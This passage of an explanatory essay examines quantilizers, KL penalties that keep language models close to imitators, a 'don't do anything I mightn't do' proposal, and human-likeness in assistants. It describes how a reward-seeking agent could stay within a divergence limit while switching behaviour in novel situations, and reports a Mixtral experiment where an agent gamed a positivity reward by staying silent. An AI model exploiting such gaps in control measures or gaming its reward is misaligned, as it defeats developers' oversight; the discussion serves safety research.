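where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. The bound holds however badly the designers specified the utility.

Suppose one trader in 10,000 would place a certain order that earns a large profit but does £1 million of damage to the market. The expected damage from imitating traders is £100 per decision. A maximiser that considers only profit might place the order every time, doing £1 million of damage per decision. A 0.1-quantilizer would place it at most once in 1,000 decisions, so its expected damage is at most £1,000 per decision. With a 0.01-quantilizer, the expected damage could reach £10,000.

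MIRI describes the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing, and it closely matches Simon's idea. Suppose a person thinks of actions at random, with the probabilities in D, and takes the first one that is good enough. If a fraction q of what comes to mind is good enough, her choices are exactly those of a q-quantilizer. The satisficing traveller, who takes the bicycle or the taxi, whichever comes to mind first, is a quantilizer with q = 2/3. This limited search keeps her away from extreme options that rarely occur to anyone.

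The protection can weaken over many decisions. Suppose a disaster takes six steps, and a person takes each one with a probability of 1%. She would complete all six about once in a trillion attempts. A system that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to each step might take each one with a probability of 10%. It would then complete all six about once in a million attempts, a million times as often as the person would. MIRI adds that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution, and behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

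The bound also depends on the people being imitated. *When to use quantilization* assumes that the teachers' reward accounts for the mistakes they often make themselves. Shared biases can easily break this assumption. The traveller who forgets about traffic takes the taxi on 59.2% of trips, and if she also scores the options, she will rank the taxi first. A 0.5-quantilizer would then always take the taxi, and its true expected utility would be 1.00, compared with 1.31 for plain imitation. If someone else scored the options correctly, the same quantilizer would cycle on about 72% of trips and achieve 1.72.

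### Staying close to an imitator while seeking reward

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning limits language models in a related way, by keeping them close to an earlier model, which may be a pure imitator. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as an update of beliefs, with the imitator as the starting point and the reward as evidence. Something harmful that was very unlikely under the imitator might therefore seem bound to stay unlikely.

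Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why keeping an agent close to an imitator of a person is unreliable. One reason is that the agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the person. Suppose an engineer never deletes the backups, but her imitator deletes them with a probability of one in 1,000. Training the imitator barely corrects this error, because the penalty is only about 0.001 on each occasion. An agent that also deletes the backups one time in 1,000 then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the engineer.

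Reward can also make an unlikely behaviour certain with only a moderate divergence from the imitator. If the imitator would behave in a particular way in one conversation out of N, an agent that always behaves that way has a divergence of ln N. For a divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), N is about 22,000. Few people would consider a quantilizer with the same divergence cautious, since its q would be about 1/22,000.

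The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose the imitator has observed engineers for years, but never in snow. One explanation is that the engineers will carry on as before, and another is that they will carry on until the first snowfall and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data perfectly. If the second takes Δ more bits to write down, the imitator gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. An agent that switches to seeking reward when it snows therefore needs a divergence from the imitator of no more than about Δ × ln 2.

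With Δ = 100, that is 69 nats over the agent's lifetime, or about 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens. More data help only if they include snow, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. They therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence rather than the average per token.

An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, also tested part of the argument. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student. A separate program rewarded the agent according to how positive each of the student's replies was. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When its total divergence from the base model was limited to 20 nats, the agent learned to write nothing, so that the student wrote nothing either. Starting this pattern used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing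 it added very little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so they think the agent had moved further from people than from the imitator. That is plausible, but web text also contains blank forms and broken transcripts, where an empty line after "Teacher:" is normal. The experiment shows that a fairly tight limit can permit worse behaviour. It does not test the claim about new situations, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

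People's own defects create a similar weakness even if the imitator is perfect. If one writer in 1,000 is a swindler, an agent can write like a swindler for an entire conversation with a divergence of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the conversation lasts. Exploiting random errors uses more divergence than exploiting a persistent character, because each independent slip adds to the total. A limit on divergence from human behaviour therefore gives the least protection against bad conduct that some people keep up consistently.

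### Asking for help

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do", under which an imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation it still considers plausible. If three explanations assign probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0% to deleting the backups, the imitator uses 0%. The probabilities may then add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. An agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the person, as long as the true explanation is among those considered.

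Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. In theory, requests for help become rarer, but they would come mostly in unfamiliar situations, where the person's own judgement is also likely to be poor. The guarantee covers only things that the demonstrators would never do, so it doesn't protect against their ordinary mistakes.

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the approach works only until someone wants the AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another doubted that imitation is a worse guide than rewards in new situations, because if we can work out what deserves a reward there, we can probably also work out what normal behaviour would be. A third answered that rewards often generalise further than behaviour, since we can recognise that curing malaria is good even if the cure involves steps that no person would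 have thought of.

The third reader is right about malaria, where the result is easy to check, but less so about a persuasive report or a financial plan, where raters may reward an answer because they share its mistake. For such tasks, keeping the system close to human behaviour limits the damage from a bad reward, but relying on people's judgement of the result reintroduces their biases.

### Is human-likeness worth training for?

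Developers have to decide how human an everyday assistant should be. Post-training has been found to make models less human-like, and Plisiecki (2026) asks in *Should we train LLMs to be human?* whether this is a loss. A model that no longer behaves like people might understand their needs less well. But some human behaviour gets in the way of helping, and few users want an assistant that becomes distressed halfway through a task.

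Plisiecki and colleagues gave psychological questionnaires to many models and found that the models differed most in how far they attributed experiences to themselves. The researchers called this the Pinocchio dimension. It includes neuroticism, vivid imagination and inner speech, and to a lesser extent positive emotions. Newer models tended to score lower, which might mean that developers are removing unwelcome traits on purpose. But a few high-end models accounted for most of the trend, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro were at opposite ends of the scale, although they probably share a base model. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

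Sounding human is also different from judging as people do. An assistant could sound very human and make few human errors, or sound like a machine and have all of people's biases. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, note that human-like language might make a model more pleasant to use but might also lead people to rely on it too much.

Plisiecki leaves open whether models that behave less like people are also worse at understanding them. The experiments with gambles suggest that they can be, since the models that Liu and colleagues tested predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. But they aren't necessarily worse, since a chess program can predict a beginner's blunder at one setting and play the best move at another.

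### The saver who procrastinates

Suppose a woman means to move £200 into savings every payday, but does so in only three months out of twelve. By giving up the money, she loses 5 units of enjoyment now and gains 8 later. When she decides, she counts anything in the future at half its value. On payday the gain feels like 4, which is less than the 5 she would lose, so she puts it off. When she thinks about next month, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so she halves both, and the gain of 4 is larger than the loss of 2.5. So she sincerely plans to save next month, and usually doesn't. In the three months when she does save, perhaps there is less that she wants to buy.

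An assistant trained to imitate her would make the transfer in a quarter of months and save an average of £600 a year. If it instead always took her most common action, it would never make the transfer and would save nothing. Her procrastination is a bias, and always choosing her most common action makes it worse.

An assistant that did what she would endorse on reflection might save the full £2,400. It could suggest a standing order, so that she decides once, in advance, and can cancel whenever she likes. This is the best case for assistants that correct people's mistakes, because the assistant helps her do what she already intends and she keeps the final say.

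A system that only predicts her behaviour would forecast £600. A shop could use that forecast to send her an advertisement on payday, but the assistant needs it too, because it shows that a reminder probably won't be enough. So it makes sense to train an assistant to predict human weaknesses accurately, but that is not a reason to train it to have them.

What she would endorse is the hardest of the three to establish. Her behaviour alone cannot show whether she procrastinates or sensibly keeps cash for emergencies. The assistant can ask her, but people may describe the habits they would like to have rather than the ones they would accept. Treating her advance plan as her real preference is also an assumption, though a reasonable one here. The assistant can correct her arithmetic without much hesitation, but where an apparent mistake might be a preference, it should offer the correction and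 let her decide.

Helping her also conflicts with the proposal to keep an AI system close to an imitator. An assistant that saves every month diverges from her behaviour by 12 × ln 4, or 16.6 nats a year, while one that never saves diverges by 12 × ln(4/3), or 3.5 nats. A limit of 10 nats a year would therefore allow the assistant to never save, but not to save every month. This is because divergence measures how unusual the assistant's conduct would be for her, and reliably correcting a frequent mistake is very unusual. Developers who want such corrections could have the assistant imitate the choices she makes in advance instead of those she makes on payday, or allow larger departures where she has agreed to them and can easily reverse them.
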